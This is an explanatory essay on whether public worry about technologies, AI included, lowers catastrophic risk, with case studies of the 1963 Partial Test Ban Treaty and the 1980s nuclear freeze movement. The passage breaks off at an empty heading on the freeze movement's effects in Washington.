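# Public concern about AI and other technologies as a way to reduce catastrophic risk

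## From public worry to lower risk: the steps and how each can be tested

Since 1945, public alarm about a technology has several times preceded a new law or treaty. Fear of radioactive fallout came before the 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, and fear of reactor accidents came before some countries closed nuclear power stations. Campaigners, funders and some companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) now hope that worried voters will similarly push governments into policies that make a global catastrophe less likely.

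In September 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. A week later, Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported a second poll with a similar mood. But nobody can say whether this worry has lowered the danger, let alone by how much. Several steps lie between a survey answer and a smaller chance of disaster. Most of them leave some trace in polls, votes or archives, but the last step leaves very little.

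### Catastrophic risk, concern and salience

Catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that kills or gravely harms a large share of humanity, including human extinction. This definition excludes most of what people dislike about new technologies. A reactor accident that contaminates a province does not qualify, nor does a wave of job losses, though either may frighten more voters than catastrophic risk does. Because a risk is a probability, a policy can reduce it without any visible change in the world.

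Concern is how worried people tell pollsters they are about an issue. Salience is how much the issue matters to them compared with other issues when they vote, give money or act. In the United States, climate change is an example of high concern with low salience. In March 2026, Gallup found that 44% of adults worried about it a great deal and another 22% a fair amount. Gallup also asks people most months to name the country's most important problem in their own words. In September 2026, 1% named the environment, pollution or climate change, while 30% named the government or poor leadership and 13% the cost of living, according to Gallup's *Most Important Problem*. Another 1% named computers and technology, presumably the category that includes worries about AI. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reported that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war were voters'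 top priorities before that autumn's midterm elections.

The 1% figures are an imperfect measure of how much people care about an issue. Jennings and Wlezien (2011) found in *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?* that people gave strikingly similar answers when asked for the "most important problem" and the "most important issue", and that both answers mostly reflected how bad people thought a problem was at the time. So a person who would switch parties over climate policy may still answer "inflation" in a month of high prices. If surveys instead ask how much each issue matters to people personally, respondents can call everything very important, according to Good Authority (2024), a site where political scientists explain research to general readers. People's actions are probably better evidence of how much they care than either kind of answer.

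The distinction matters because politicians mostly hear from people who act. Polls show majority support for gun control in the United States, yet bills fail against opposition from smaller groups whose members vote, donate and write letters on that one subject. Good Authority calls such groups "issue publics". Salience, unlike concern, is also scarce, so an issue can drop down the list of most important problems simply because another one has grown. The share of Americans who named an economic problem as the most important one was 86% in February 2009, after the financial crisis, and 9% in September 2020, during the pandemic.

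### Six steps

The route from awareness to a safer world is a causal chain of six steps, and each calls for a different kind of evidence.

| Step | What happens | What would count as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Awareness | People learn that the danger exists | Surveys of what people have heard; the dates and volume of news coverage and web searches |
| 2. Concern | They say that it worries them | The same question in the same words, before and after a campaign or event; a gap between people who met the message and similar people who did not |
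| 3. Salience | The worry starts to weigh against other issues | Votes, donations, letters and attendance at rallies; "most important problem" answers as a rougher guide |
| 4. Official response | Legislators, ministers or regulators react with a hearing, a bill or a new negotiating position | Private records in which officials discuss public opinion before they decide; differences between officials with worried voters and officials without them |
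| 5. Policy | A law, treaty or rule takes effect and changes what governments or companies do | The text, its enforcement, and conduct that departs from existing plans |
| 6. Lower risk | The chance of a catastrophe falls | Counts of things that could cause one, such as weapons or accidents; an account of how the policy acts on them |

Real events don't always follow this sequence. Officials sometimes act on expert advice before the public has heard of a danger, and a small issue public (the people who care strongly about a particular issue) can move a legislature while majority opinion stays the same. Still, anyone who claims that a campaign made the world safer by worrying people is claiming that each step happened and led to the next. Political scientists use the word "responsiveness" for the degree to which officials change policy because opinion changed, and a separate literature tries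 to measure it. The difficulty is showing that the change in opinion caused the change in policy.

### Why opinion and policy can move together by accident

An accident can cause both public worry and new policy, so the two can rise together whether or not one affects the other. Suppose a reactor melts down, polls show a jump in worry about nuclear power, and a year later the government tightens its safety rules. Voters may have forced the change. Or engineers may have studied the wreck, found an unknown fault and told the regulator, who would have acted even without public pressure. Protests raise the same problem. Madestam, Shoag and colleagues (2013) note in *Do Political Protests Matter?* that political preferences which researchers cannot observe are likely to determine both how many people protest and what policy follows.

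Influence also runs from leaders to the public. An elite cue is a signal from a party, leader or expert that tells people what to think about an issue. If a president announces a treaty and support for it then rises, a later poll will show policy in line with opinion, although the president moved first. Party loyalty may explain much of this influence. In March 2026, Gallup's *Healthcare Reclaims Top Spot Among U.S. Domestic Worries* reported that Republicans' average worry had fallen sharply, with Donald Trump in the second year of a presidential term. Some Republicans may have judged that the country was in better hands, which differs somewhat from taking a cue, but the drop is hard to explain as politicians following voters. Research on deliberate attempts to raise an issue is mixed. Good Authority leans towards the view that events matter more than messages, and that politicians more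 often take advantage of existing public attention than create it.

Famous campaigns are a biased sample of public pressure, because people remember the ones that ended in a treaty or a well-known law and forget the ones that failed. Gethin and Pons (2024), in *The Limited Effects of U.S. Protests*, avoided this bias by starting from a database of nearly all protests in the United States between 2017 and 2022. They identified 14 waves, on subjects that included gun control, immigration and the environment, and tracked internet activity, surveys, election results and politicians' behavior before and after each one began. Protests generated a lot of online activity but had minimal effects on the other measures. The notable exception was the Black Lives Matter wave after George Floyd's death, which raised support for the Democratic Party and legislative activity on racial issues. Because the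 method looks for changes around the start of a wave, it could miss an influence that takes a decade to build. Even so, one clear exception among 14 waves is a much lower rate of success than a list of famous victories would suggest.

The remaining obstacle is that a catastrophe that did not happen may never have been likely, in which case the policy credited with preventing it had little risk to reduce. For example, no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Treaties and public horror may have prevented another such attack, or the chance of one may have been small throughout.

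### Why the last step is the hardest

A little arithmetic shows how weak a record of no events is as evidence. Let p be the chance of a catastrophe in any one year, and assume for simplicity that p stays constant and that each year is independent of the others. The chance of getting through n years without a catastrophe is then

(1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 1%, the chance of 80 quiet years is 0.99⁸⁰, or about 45%. If a policy at the start of the period cuts p in half, the chance rises to 0.995⁸⁰, or about 67%. Seeing 80 quiet years therefore favors "the policy halved the risk" over "the policy did nothing" by a factor of only 67/45, or about 1.5. A factor of 20 would take nearly 600 quiet years. For a law that has been in force for five quiet years, the factor is about 1.03, so the record is almost useless as a test of whether the law worked.

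Years without a catastrophe do rule out a high annual chance of one. If the chance had been above roughly 3.7% a year, the probability of going 80 years without a catastrophe would have been below 5%. But annual chances of 1%, 0.1% and 0.001% are all consistent with the record, and most disputes about catastrophic risk are over chances in that range. The record is even weaker evidence about extinction, because people can only ever observe a past in which it hasn't happened.

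Claims about the sixth step therefore rest on something countable and an argument that connects the count to the risk, and the argument is often the weaker of the two. For example, having fewer warheads reduces the damage a nuclear war could do, but may or may not reduce the chance of one starting.

### Counterfactuals, process tracing and natural experiments

A counterfactual is what would have happened without the campaign, event or change in opinion. Every causal claim implies one, but nobody can observe it. An investigator can at best specify exactly what is being removed, because removing an accident gives a different answer from removing only the campaign that followed it. A campaign may also bring forward by five years a policy that was coming anyway. If that policy lowers the annual chance of catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point, the campaign reduces the total risk by about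 half a percentage point, all of it within those five years.

Process tracing tests a causal claim in one case against records of who knew, said and decided what, and when. *The Logic of Process Tracing Tests in the Social Sciences* explains that it has to establish that the supposed cause occurred, that the outcome occurred, and that the cause produced the outcome. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, sorts evidence by how strongly it can support or undermine a claim. Suppose the claim is that public fear made a senator vote for a treaty. Evidence that the vote came during a wave of protest is a "straw in the wind", which makes the claim a little more plausible but neither confirms nor refutes it. Whether the senator knew about the fear before voting is a "hoop" test, because the claim fails if the senator did not know, though knowing does not prove it. A private memo in which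 the senator opposes the treaty on its merits but agrees to it for fear of the voters would be a "smoking gun". It would strongly support the claim, but its absence would not refute it. A "doubly decisive" test would confirm one explanation and eliminate all the others. In social science, a single piece of evidence is seldom enough for this, so investigators have to combine several.

Researchers can even use the method to study why something did not happen. Collier's example is Tannenwald's 1999 study of why the United States did not use nuclear weapons again after the Second World War. Tannenwald argued that public horror at the first use became a taboo that policy makers themselves accepted. The study drew on official documents, memoirs and biographies, and weighed the taboo against rival explanations. Such records can show why officials held back in a particular crisis, but not how likely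 other officials would have been to use the weapons.

In a natural experiment, a real event affects some people or places and not others almost by chance, so researchers can compare the two groups. Most simple comparisons are misleading because organizers choose to hold rallies where they already have supporters, and those places would have voted differently anyway. Researchers can avoid this problem if something unrelated to politics, such as weather, determines which rallies are large.

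### Rain and the Tea Party rallies

The Tea Party was a conservative and libertarian movement that formed in early 2009 to oppose the US federal government's response to the financial crisis. It held its first large set of national rallies on April 15, 2009, the US tax filing deadline, drawing an estimated 440,000 to 810,000 people to more than 500 sites. The movement had nothing to do with catastrophic risk, but its rallies are useful here because organizers fixed the date in advance and could not choose the weather.

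Madestam and colleagues compared 588 counties that got at least a tenth of an inch of rain that day with 2,170 that got less. They adjusted for each county's historical likelihood of rain in April, along with its population, income, unemployment and past votes, to compare places with similar odds of rain. Wet and dry counties had voted similarly in 2008. On average, 0.16% of a county's population attended, and rain reduced attendance by 0.08 percentage points, or about half.

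Eighteen months later the dry places looked different. In districts with a dry rally, people were 5.7 percentage points more likely to support the Tea Party strongly, against an average of 12%. Dry counties had about 13% more local organizers, and their residents gave more to a Tea Party fund. In the 2010 elections to the House of Representatives, the share of the population that voted Republican was 1.04 points higher. Dividing the effect of rain on votes by its effect on attendance gives the effect per protester:

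1.04 ÷ 0.082 ≈ 12.7

So each additional protester was associated with about a dozen additional Republican votes. Members of Congress from districts where the rally had been dry also voted more conservatively in 2010. They scored 3 to 4 points higher on a 100-point scale of conservative voting, which amounts to about one more conservative vote out of 24. Democratic members from those districts were 9.4 percentage points more likely to retire.

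Madestam and colleagues conclude that the rallies built local networks, which then changed minds and got people to vote. The results count against the theory that big crowds matter because politicians learn from them what voters already think. When a crowd is big because the weather was sunny, its size isn't evidence of what the district thinks. The effect on members' votes also did not fade in 2010 as other information came in.

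There are two reasons to doubt these numbers. First, dividing one effect by the other makes sense only if rain influenced later votes through attendance alone. Rain may also have made the rallies duller for those who came, and newspapers in rainy areas ran about a fifth to a quarter fewer articles on the Tea Party that week. Mellon, in *Rain, rain, go away*, reviewed 289 studies and found 194 potential violations of this assumption in research that uses weather as a stand-in for something else. Second, neighboring counties tend to have similar weather and similar political trends. *Spurious Weather Effects* (2015) shows in simulations that standard tests can then detect a nonexistent effect in up to 99% of cases.

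The Tea Party study partly addresses the geographical problem by repeating its analysis with rainfall from 627 other April days from 1980 to 2008, when there were no rallies. Only 1% of those days gave an effect on attendance as large, in either direction, as the real one, compared with 9% for the Republican vote. The finding that rain reduced attendance therefore looks solid. The gain in votes is likely but less certain, and the figure of a dozen votes per protester is best treated as a rough estimate. The estimate that the rallies brought Republicans 3.2 to 5.8 million votes nationwide is even less certain, since the low end of the statistical range would make it much smaller.

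At most, the study covers the steps from salience to official response. The researchers acknowledge that many of the bills would have passed or failed regardless of one member's vote, and they did not study the effects of the laws that passed.

### What to ask of each case

Few campaigns about dangerous technologies offer a natural experiment, such as rain that happened to reduce turnout at some protests, so the evidence on them is mostly records, dates and comparisons between countries. Five questions help distinguish the steps from public worry to lower risk.

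Testing these steps involves asking what people feared, what they demanded and what governments enacted. People who worry about AI can fear different things. More Americans told the Quinnipiac University Poll that they were concerned about people using AI to do harm than about AI agents doing harm on their own. A frightened public may want a technology banned, or only slowed, as CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found for AI. Governments often enact something narrower than the public demanded, and sometimes only a promise with no means of enforcement.

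One test is whether the policy addressed the catastrophic risk. A government can do what worried people asked for and leave the larger danger in place, because the part of a technology that frightens people may not be the part that could kill a large share of them. Another test is whether something other than public concern could explain the result. A manufacturer may already have had a substitute ready to sell, or a power station may have been losing money for years before the protests began.

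## Fear of radioactive fallout and the 1963 test ban

On August 5, 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. By then, people in many countries had worried for nine years about fallout, the radioactive dust that a nuclear explosion throws into the air and that later falls, often with rain. The usual account is that this worry led to the treaty, and the evidence is good for some steps in that account and thin for others.

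### How fallout became a household worry

On February 28, 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb in the Pacific under the code name Castle Bravo. The testers expected an explosion equal to 8 million tons of TNT and got 15 million, about 1,000 times the Hiroshima bomb. A military analysis in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a collection of declassified US documents, put the area of life-threatening contamination at about 5,000 square miles. Radioactive ash fell on the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, and radiation contributed to one member's death. Within weeks the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing.

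Most voters lived far from the nuclear tests in the Pacific, but strontium-90, a radioactive product of nuclear explosions, reached them through their food. It settles on grass, passes through cows into milk, and ends up in children's bones and teeth because the body treats it like calcium. *From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer, 1984), which draws on the historian Robert Divine's study of the test ban debate, reports that strontium-90 began to show up in American wheat and milk in 1959. That year the Saturday Evening Post ran a two-part feature called "Fallout: The Silent Killer". The Atomic Energy Commission, the agency responsible for the tests, denied that they harmed anyone's health, although its own internal studies raised questions about strontium-90 in food.

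In December 1958, a committee of scientists and other St. Louis residents decided to measure strontium-90 from fallout in baby teeth. Volunteers collected almost 15,000 teeth in the first year and nearly 300,000 by 1970. Washington University in St. Louis' *St. Louis Baby Tooth Survey, 1959-1970* credits early results with helping to persuade President John F. Kennedy to negotiate the treaty, but cites no record of his reaction to them. The laboratory did not start work until 1961, according to Missouri Encyclopedia. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Incisors in the heartland* reports the survey's most famous finding, that St. Louis children born in 1963 had 50 times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as those born in 1950. This finding came too late to influence the treaty, because children born in 1963 did not begin to lose their teeth until about 1969. Earlier results did reach the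 Senate in 1963, when the physician Eric Reiss presented them in support of the treaty. The survey may have mattered more for raising awareness, since it sent forms to every school in the city and county and so involved thousands of parents.

National campaigns against nuclear testing grew up at the same time. The National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) began in November 1957 with a newspaper advertisement by its co-chair, the magazine editor Norman Cousins. A later SANE advertisement showed the pediatrician Benjamin Spock frowning at a small girl, above the words "Dr. Spock Is Worried." In January 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling presented the United Nations with a petition against testing signed by thousands of scientists. Women Strike for Peace began in November 1961 with a one-day strike by women in many American cities.

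### Two questions that people answered differently

Most Americans did not draw the conclusion these campaigners wanted. *The Politics of Failure* (Graham, 1989), a political science dissertation, reviewed 42 national polls, 18 state polls and one poll of elites on testing. People were willing to stop testing if the Soviet Union did too, but hardly anyone wanted the United States to stop alone. The table gives Graham's figures, except the one from late 1959, which comes from Boyer.

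| Date | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| April 1954 | Call off the remaining hydrogen bomb tests, or go ahead? | 71% go ahead |
| March 1955 | Should the United States stop its tests? | 15% yes, 80% no |
| March 1955 | What if all countries, including Russia, agreed to stop? | About 65% in favor, counting the 15% above |
| April 1957 | Is there real danger from fallout? | 52% yes |
| Late 1959 | Should the pause in testing continue? | 77% yes |
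| September 1961 (Minnesota) | Was the United States right to resume tests after Russia did? | 89% yes |
| November 1961 | Is there enough fallout in the air now to be a danger? | 61% no |

Support for a ban that applied to both sides was already high in 1955, before SANE existed. The share of people who could explain fallout rose from 17% in 1955 to 56% in 1961, but only 10% to 20% gave it as their reason for wanting tests to stop or for supporting a ban. When Gallup asked in 1959 about the most important problem facing the country, between 1% and 3% named nuclear testing. Graham concludes that fallout did little to shape mass opinion, and that people who worried about it still saw it as a future danger and distrusted the Soviet Union more than they feared fallout.

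That seems right about majorities, but Graham is too quick to dismiss the minority. Even 10% to 20% of the population would be a large issue public. Graham also says that the pause in testing which began in 1958 went against majority opinion, which is hard to reconcile with a Gallup poll from November 1959 in which 77% wanted it to continue. The poll question described the pause as an agreement with Russia, which probably accounts for the high figure.

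Opinion also followed policy. Before President Dwight Eisenhower came out for a ban in 1957, college graduates favored testing more than other people did. Afterwards they supported a ban more strongly than the general public, as one would expect if better-informed people were taking their cue from political leaders.

### The pause in testing, 1958 to 1961

Eisenhower's administration at first treated the alarm as a public relations problem. After Bravo, officials held press conferences and showed a film of an earlier hydrogen bomb test on prime-time television, and Eisenhower announced that the country would not build bigger hydrogen bombs. But in June 1954 he reaffirmed his opposition to a test ban. Adlai Stevenson, the Democratic candidate for president, campaigned in 1956 for a halt to large tests and lost heavily. Graham thinks Stevenson set back the cause of a test ban, because voters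 understood him to be proposing that America stop alone.

By 1958 the United States had shown that it could test large weapons underground, so it would lose less by giving up tests in the air. In March a panel under the physicist Hans Bethe advised that it expected American weapons to be ahead of Soviet ones in nearly every weight class by the end of the year, so a ban might preserve a lead. A few days later the Soviet Union announced that it was stopping its tests. In April the secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, asked advisers whether refining nuclear weapons was worth "the moral isolation of the United States".

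Dulles was clearly weighing public opinion, though largely foreign opinion. He was afraid of losing Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom as allies. American voters mattered too, since Eisenhower mentioned public pressure and had confidential polls showing support for a ban that included the Soviet Union. In August he told a critic of the pause that continued testing offered only an endless arms race. The United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union then stopped testing and opened talks in Geneva on October 31.

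The talks stalled over how to detect underground tests. Monitoring stations could detect explosions in the air fairly easily, but they could confuse a small underground test with an earthquake, so American negotiators wanted inspectors on Soviet soil. A conference of experts had proposed 170 stations, which it thought would identify 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons (a kiloton is the force of 1,000 tons of TNT). In January 1959 American officials announced that, based on new data, identifying these tests would be much harder than the experts had thought. Burr and Montford explain that the officials were wrong because Air Force analysts had overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes, and that secrecy hid the mistake for several years.

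The United States and the Soviet Union came close to a test ban deal in the spring of 1960, before the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane. On September 1, 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union resumed testing. Kennedy resumed underground tests two weeks later and atmospheric tests the following spring. The two countries exploded more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962. After seven years of warnings about fallout, Americans were still unwilling to refrain from testing while the Soviet Union tested.

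### Kennedy, Khrushchev and the inspectors

Kennedy had supported a complete ban in the 1960 campaign. According to the documents, his main reasons were the spread of nuclear weapons and pressure from abroad and from Democrats such as Senator Hubert Humphrey. In March 1963 he told reporters that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and called this "the greatest possible danger". China worried him most. His officials hoped that a treaty would isolate the Chinese program, and even considered joining the Soviet Union in military action against it. Graham did find that Kennedy's advisers wanted the public to see them working for a complete ban, but Kennedy could have wanted this treaty even if he had not been concerned about fallout.

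The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war and gave both leaders a reason to reach an agreement. Wittner's *Looking Back* describes how Cousins then carried messages between them. In December 1962 Cousins spent more than three hours with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, who soon sent Kennedy proposals for a ban. By then the two sides were closer on inspections. American officials had lowered their demand from 20 a year to 8 or 10, and Kennedy was willing to consider 5 or 6. Khrushchev offered 2 or 3, believing Kennedy would accept between 2 and 4, and felt betrayed when Kennedy asked for more. Cousins went back in April 1963 to calm Khrushchev down, then urged Kennedy to give a speech on peace. Kennedy gave it at American University on June 10, using part of a draft by Cousins. Khrushchev called it the best speech by an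 American president since Roosevelt.

A complete ban was not achievable by then. Khrushchev would not admit more inspectors, and a private count in May found that a complete ban would fall ten votes short in the Senate. Eisenhower and Kennedy had each proposed a treaty that allowed underground tests, which needed no inspectors. The Moscow talks opened on July 15 and produced an agreement in ten days. The treaty covered the tests that caused fallout at least partly because those were the easiest to detect from outside the testing country.

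Accounts differ on how much credit the protesters deserve. The Arms Control Association's *The Power of Women Strike for Peace* reports that Jerome Wiesner, who was in a position to know as Kennedy's science adviser, later said that Women Strike for Peace, SANE and Pauling had persuaded Kennedy to support the treaty, rather than the government's arms control experts. But Graham, who interviewed former advisers in the late 1980s, reports that Kennedy decided on a limited treaty before he realized how popular a ban on both sides would be, and later regretted it. Both accounts can be true if the campaigners persuaded Kennedy directly without convincing him that the country was behind them. Cousins clearly had direct access to Kennedy. His case is good evidence that a well-placed activist can influence a president, but weak evidence that worried voters can. American worry also can't explain why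 Khrushchev signed, since he wanted to keep nuclear weapons out of West German hands and to isolate China.

### The White House campaigns for its own treaty

Once the treaty existed, Kennedy worked to shape public opinion about it. He set up a Citizens Committee for a Nuclear Test Ban, which Cousins ran behind the scenes, planning the campaign with Kennedy and White House officials. Common Dreams (2013) recounts a meeting on August 7 at which Kennedy told the organizers that their job was very tough and that they had his total support. Without knowledge of this official campaign, the advertisements and letters of that August could easily be mistaken for spontaneous public pressure.

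The campaign probably did not create the support, however. Graham's polls put support between about 60% and more than 80% once pollsters asked about the actual treaty, and people had already favored the same idea for eight years. These figures contradict Common Dreams, which claims that 80% of the public opposed the treaty that August. If that were true, a great many people must later have been persuaded to support it. The committee could instead make the treaty more salient by giving senators reason to think that voters were paying attention.

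Kennedy also had to win the support of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces, whose opposition could have defeated the treaty. The Acronym Institute describes a White House tape from July 9, before the Moscow talks began, in which he discussed this problem. The chiefs agreed to support the treaty in August, on conditions that included more underground testing and maintaining the ability to resume atmospheric tests. The Senate approved the treaty on September 24 by 80 votes to 19.

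Graham argues that the treaty passed the Senate because polls showed strong public support. Twenty-three senators had regularly voted against Kennedy on similar questions, so opponents needed only about a dozen more to block the treaty, but in Graham's account they saw little to gain from fighting something so popular. This is plausible, and may be the clearest influence of public opinion on the test ban. But Graham infers it from votes and timing, and the Joint Chiefs' change of position could explain many of the same votes.

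### Cleaner air and continued testing

The three signatories stopped testing in the atmosphere. France and China never signed, and France held another 50 atmospheric tests and China held 23, the last in 1980. But the two largest sources of fallout, American and Soviet atmospheric tests, had ended. Strontium-90 levels in St. Louis baby teeth rose and fell with the tests. The United Nations' scientific committee on radiation estimates that the average dose from fallout worldwide fell by about 95%, from about 0.11 millisieverts in 1963, the peak year, to about 0.005 by the 2000s. Much of that drop came from the decay of old fallout, but the dose could not have fallen this way if the superpowers had kept adding more.

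The test ban protected people's health, but the harm from fallout was well below the scale of a catastrophe. A US government study in 2001 tentatively estimated that fallout from tests in the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 cancer deaths in the United States. A nuclear war could have killed that many people in seconds, and the treaty did not reduce countries' ability to fight one.

Testing moved underground and became routine. Boyer notes that the United States held more tests in the five years after the treaty than in the five years before it, some of them with fifty times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. The comparison is a little unfair, because the United States held no tests for almost three of the earlier five years. But weapons development continued. The American stockpile grew from about 28,000 warheads in 1963 to about 31,000 in 1967, and the Soviet one kept growing for another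 two decades, from a few thousand to about 40,000. By the early 1970s the United States was fitting single missiles with several warheads, each with its own target.

None of these counts measures the chance of war. The best argument that the test ban reduced it is that the ban slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, says it did this by making tests much more expensive. Today nine countries have the bomb, well short of Kennedy's figure of 15 to 25. But China tested its first weapon 14 months after the signing, and some of Kennedy's advisers doubted that the ban would stop a determined country. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, could also explain the low number. The test ban may have made war somewhat less likely, but nobody can estimate by how much.

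### Did a partial success use up the pressure?

Public attention collapsed soon after the Senate vote. The Student Peace Union, which had drawn hundreds of delegates to its conventions, disbanded after only 25 turned up in the spring of 1964. Magazine articles about nuclear weapons fell sharply in number. Boyer reports that 64% of Americans named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem in 1959, compared with 16% in 1965. Bernard Feld, a physicist and arms control specialist, later called the treaty an "ecological blessing" but "an arms-control disaster".

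The argument behind that phrase is that fallout had been the one part of the arms race that reached people at home. Once it was gone, the weapons were out of sight, and people who had protested against contaminated milk had less reason to protest against missiles. The timing fits, and the editor Eugene Rabinowitch said something similar in January 1964, but he also blamed the end of the Cuban crisis and warmer relations with Moscow. Boyer adds the appeal of civilian nuclear power and the obscurity of nuclear strategy. The polls from 1959 and 1965 are too far apart to separate the treaty's effect from the effects of these other factors, or from that of the war in Vietnam, which gave peace activists a more urgent cause.

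Wittner takes the opposite view in *From the Partial Test Ban Treaty to a Nuclear Weapons-Free World*, calling the treaty a turning point that reduced hostility between the two governments and opened a period of détente. Later agreements followed, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty and, in 1972, the first limits on long-range missiles and missile defenses. Public concern was low when they were made, which suggests that governments could reach such deals without a mass movement. But the agreements were modest, and Boyer quotes a researcher's complaint that the only weapons systems removed were those being replaced by newer ones. More pressure might have produced stronger terms, but a complete test ban had already failed in 1963, when pressure was high.

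To win the Joint Chiefs' support for the limited ban, Kennedy committed the government to more underground tests. This was the clearest drawback of accepting less than a complete ban, because it strengthened the testing program that a complete ban would have ended. The major powers did not sign a complete ban until 1996, well after the antinuclear movement of the 1980s, and the US Senate rejected it in 1999.

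## The nuclear freeze movement and arms control in the 1980s

The next mass movement against nuclear weapons in the United States grew out of a proposal by Randall Forsberg, an American defense researcher. In December 1979 she told a meeting of peace activists that most Americans would support their call for the United States to stop building nuclear weapons if they asked the Soviet Union to stop too. Americans had set the same condition for a test ban in the 1950s. Forsberg and three peace groups published the "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race" in April 1980. It proposed that both countries freeze the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons while keeping the ones they had.

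The United States and the Soviet Union never agreed to a freeze, but in December 1987 they signed a treaty that abolished a whole class of nuclear missiles. Historians still disagree about how much the freeze movement contributed to the treaty.

### A popular proposal with a condition attached

Many Americans feared nuclear war before most of them had heard of the freeze. In September 1981, Gallup found that 70% thought nuclear war was a real possibility (Cortright 2022, *Nuclear Anxieties, Then and Now*). A few months later, TIME's *America's Fretful Mood* reported that 63% saw a real chance of nuclear war somewhere in the world within five years. The government had caused much of this alarm. President Ronald Reagan, who took office in January 1981, was expanding the nuclear arsenal and told reporters that armies might exchange nuclear weapons in Europe without a wider war. A defense official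 said that people could survive under doors covered with dirt if there were "enough shovels to go around". In the dissertation *Nuclear-freeze movement in the United States, 1979-1984*, the sociologist David Meyer argues that careless talk, higher military spending and the breakdown of arms control created the opening for a movement. The campaigners' main contribution was to give people who were already worried a specific demand.

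The campaign grew quickly. In November 1980, voters in western Massachusetts approved a freeze resolution in 59 of 62 towns, in districts that Reagan carried on the same day. On June 12, 1982, protesters marched in New York, with crowd estimates ranging from 500,000 to a million. That fall, about a third of the American electorate could vote on the freeze, in ten states, 37 cities and counties, and Washington, D.C. It won in nine of the states and lost in only three of the localities, according to Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*. The University of Notre Dame puts the total vote at more than 18 million, with 60% in favor.

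National polls were even more favorable. Wittner cites five from 1983 that averaged 72% support and 20% opposition, almost the same as in 1982. But The Christian Science Monitor's *US public yes on freeze, no on Soviet advantage* (1982) reported a June poll in which support fell from 72% to 30% if a freeze would give the Soviet Union an advantage. Reagan's main argument against the freeze was that it would give the Soviets one. Many voters could therefore support a freeze in principle and still side with Reagan against this one. They also had doubts about the campaigners. In a poll that TIME published late in 1982, 54% thought the movement consisted mostly of people who had often protested before, and only 32% saw it as a genuine grassroots drive.

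The House of Representatives rejected a freeze resolution by two votes in 1982 and passed one in May 1983, by 278 to 149. The 1983 resolution was nonbinding, and amendments had made its text contradictory. The Republican-controlled Senate defeated a similar measure. Cortright, who ran the antinuclear group SANE in those years and has reason to credit the movement, concedes that the House resolution did nothing to restrain the arms buildup.

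Elections also showed that support for the freeze did little to decide how people voted. Meyer (2012) writes in *Froze and reversed the nuclear arms race?* that the issue contributed to the Democrats' large gains in 1982. But the country was in a recession, and a week before the election The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Freeze Issue* called the economy the most talked-about issue. In 1984 the Democrats put the freeze in their platform, and their candidate, Walter Mondale, lost in a landslide.

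### A hundred million viewers

On November 20, 1983, ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas City and the nearby town of Lawrence. About 100 million people, more than half of American adults, watched it, according to *Remember! it's Only a Movie!* (Overpeck, 2012). Freeze groups obtained advance copies, organized viewing parties and vigils, and provided discussion guides. Conservatives predicted public hysteria, and doctors cleared their schedules for distraught viewers, but telephone hotlines stayed mostly quiet.

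Few campaigns reach as large an audience as *The Day After* did, so the film is a useful test of what mass awareness can do. For *Before and after the day after*, Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986) telephoned random samples of Americans on the evening of the broadcast, before and after the film aired. They found that it did not transform people's views of nuclear war or defense spending. The only surprising change was a small boost for Reagan. The researchers also examined communications to the White House, Congress, ABC and antinuclear groups, and found no sign of a new crusade.

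Schofield and Pavelchak (1989) reported larger effects in *Fallout From The Day After*. They surveyed people two weeks before the film and again afterwards. In the second survey, nuclear war was on people's minds more, and they were less hopeful of surviving one and less sure that they wanted to. They were also less confident that they could help prevent a war, but more likely to say they intended to do something about it.

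The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Crossen and colleagues asked about policy, while Schofield and Pavelchak asked mostly about feelings, expectations and plans. They also began their surveys at different times. Newspapers and television had discussed the film for weeks, so the people Crossen and colleagues telephoned an hour before it began had already heard much of the controversy. Schofield and Pavelchak conducted their first survey earlier, so they could detect the effect of this publicity. They found that many of the changes also occurred among people who had not watched the film, which they attribute to the publicity. Other news could have had the same effect, since the United States began to deploy new missiles in West Germany at about the same time. Support for a freeze was also already above 70%, which left little room for the film to raise it.

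Reagan had watched a tape of the film at Camp David six weeks before the broadcast. He wrote in *Diary Entry* (Reagan, 1983) on October 10 that it was "very effective & left me greatly depressed". People often quote that line as evidence that the film changed American policy. For example, Craig (2023) argues in *The Day After* that the film and other events of that fall led to "a stark reversal in Reagan's rhetoric and policy". But Reagan went on to write that the lesson was to do everything possible "to have a deterrent" and to see that there was never a nuclear war, which was already his policy. On November 18 he called the film "anti-nuke" propaganda in another *Diary Entry* (Reagan, 1983) and added that "we're going to take it over". Secretary of State George Shultz appeared on ABC straight after the broadcast to say that the film showed why the country needed its deterrent. His appearance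 may help explain the boost for Reagan.

### What changed in Washington, and when

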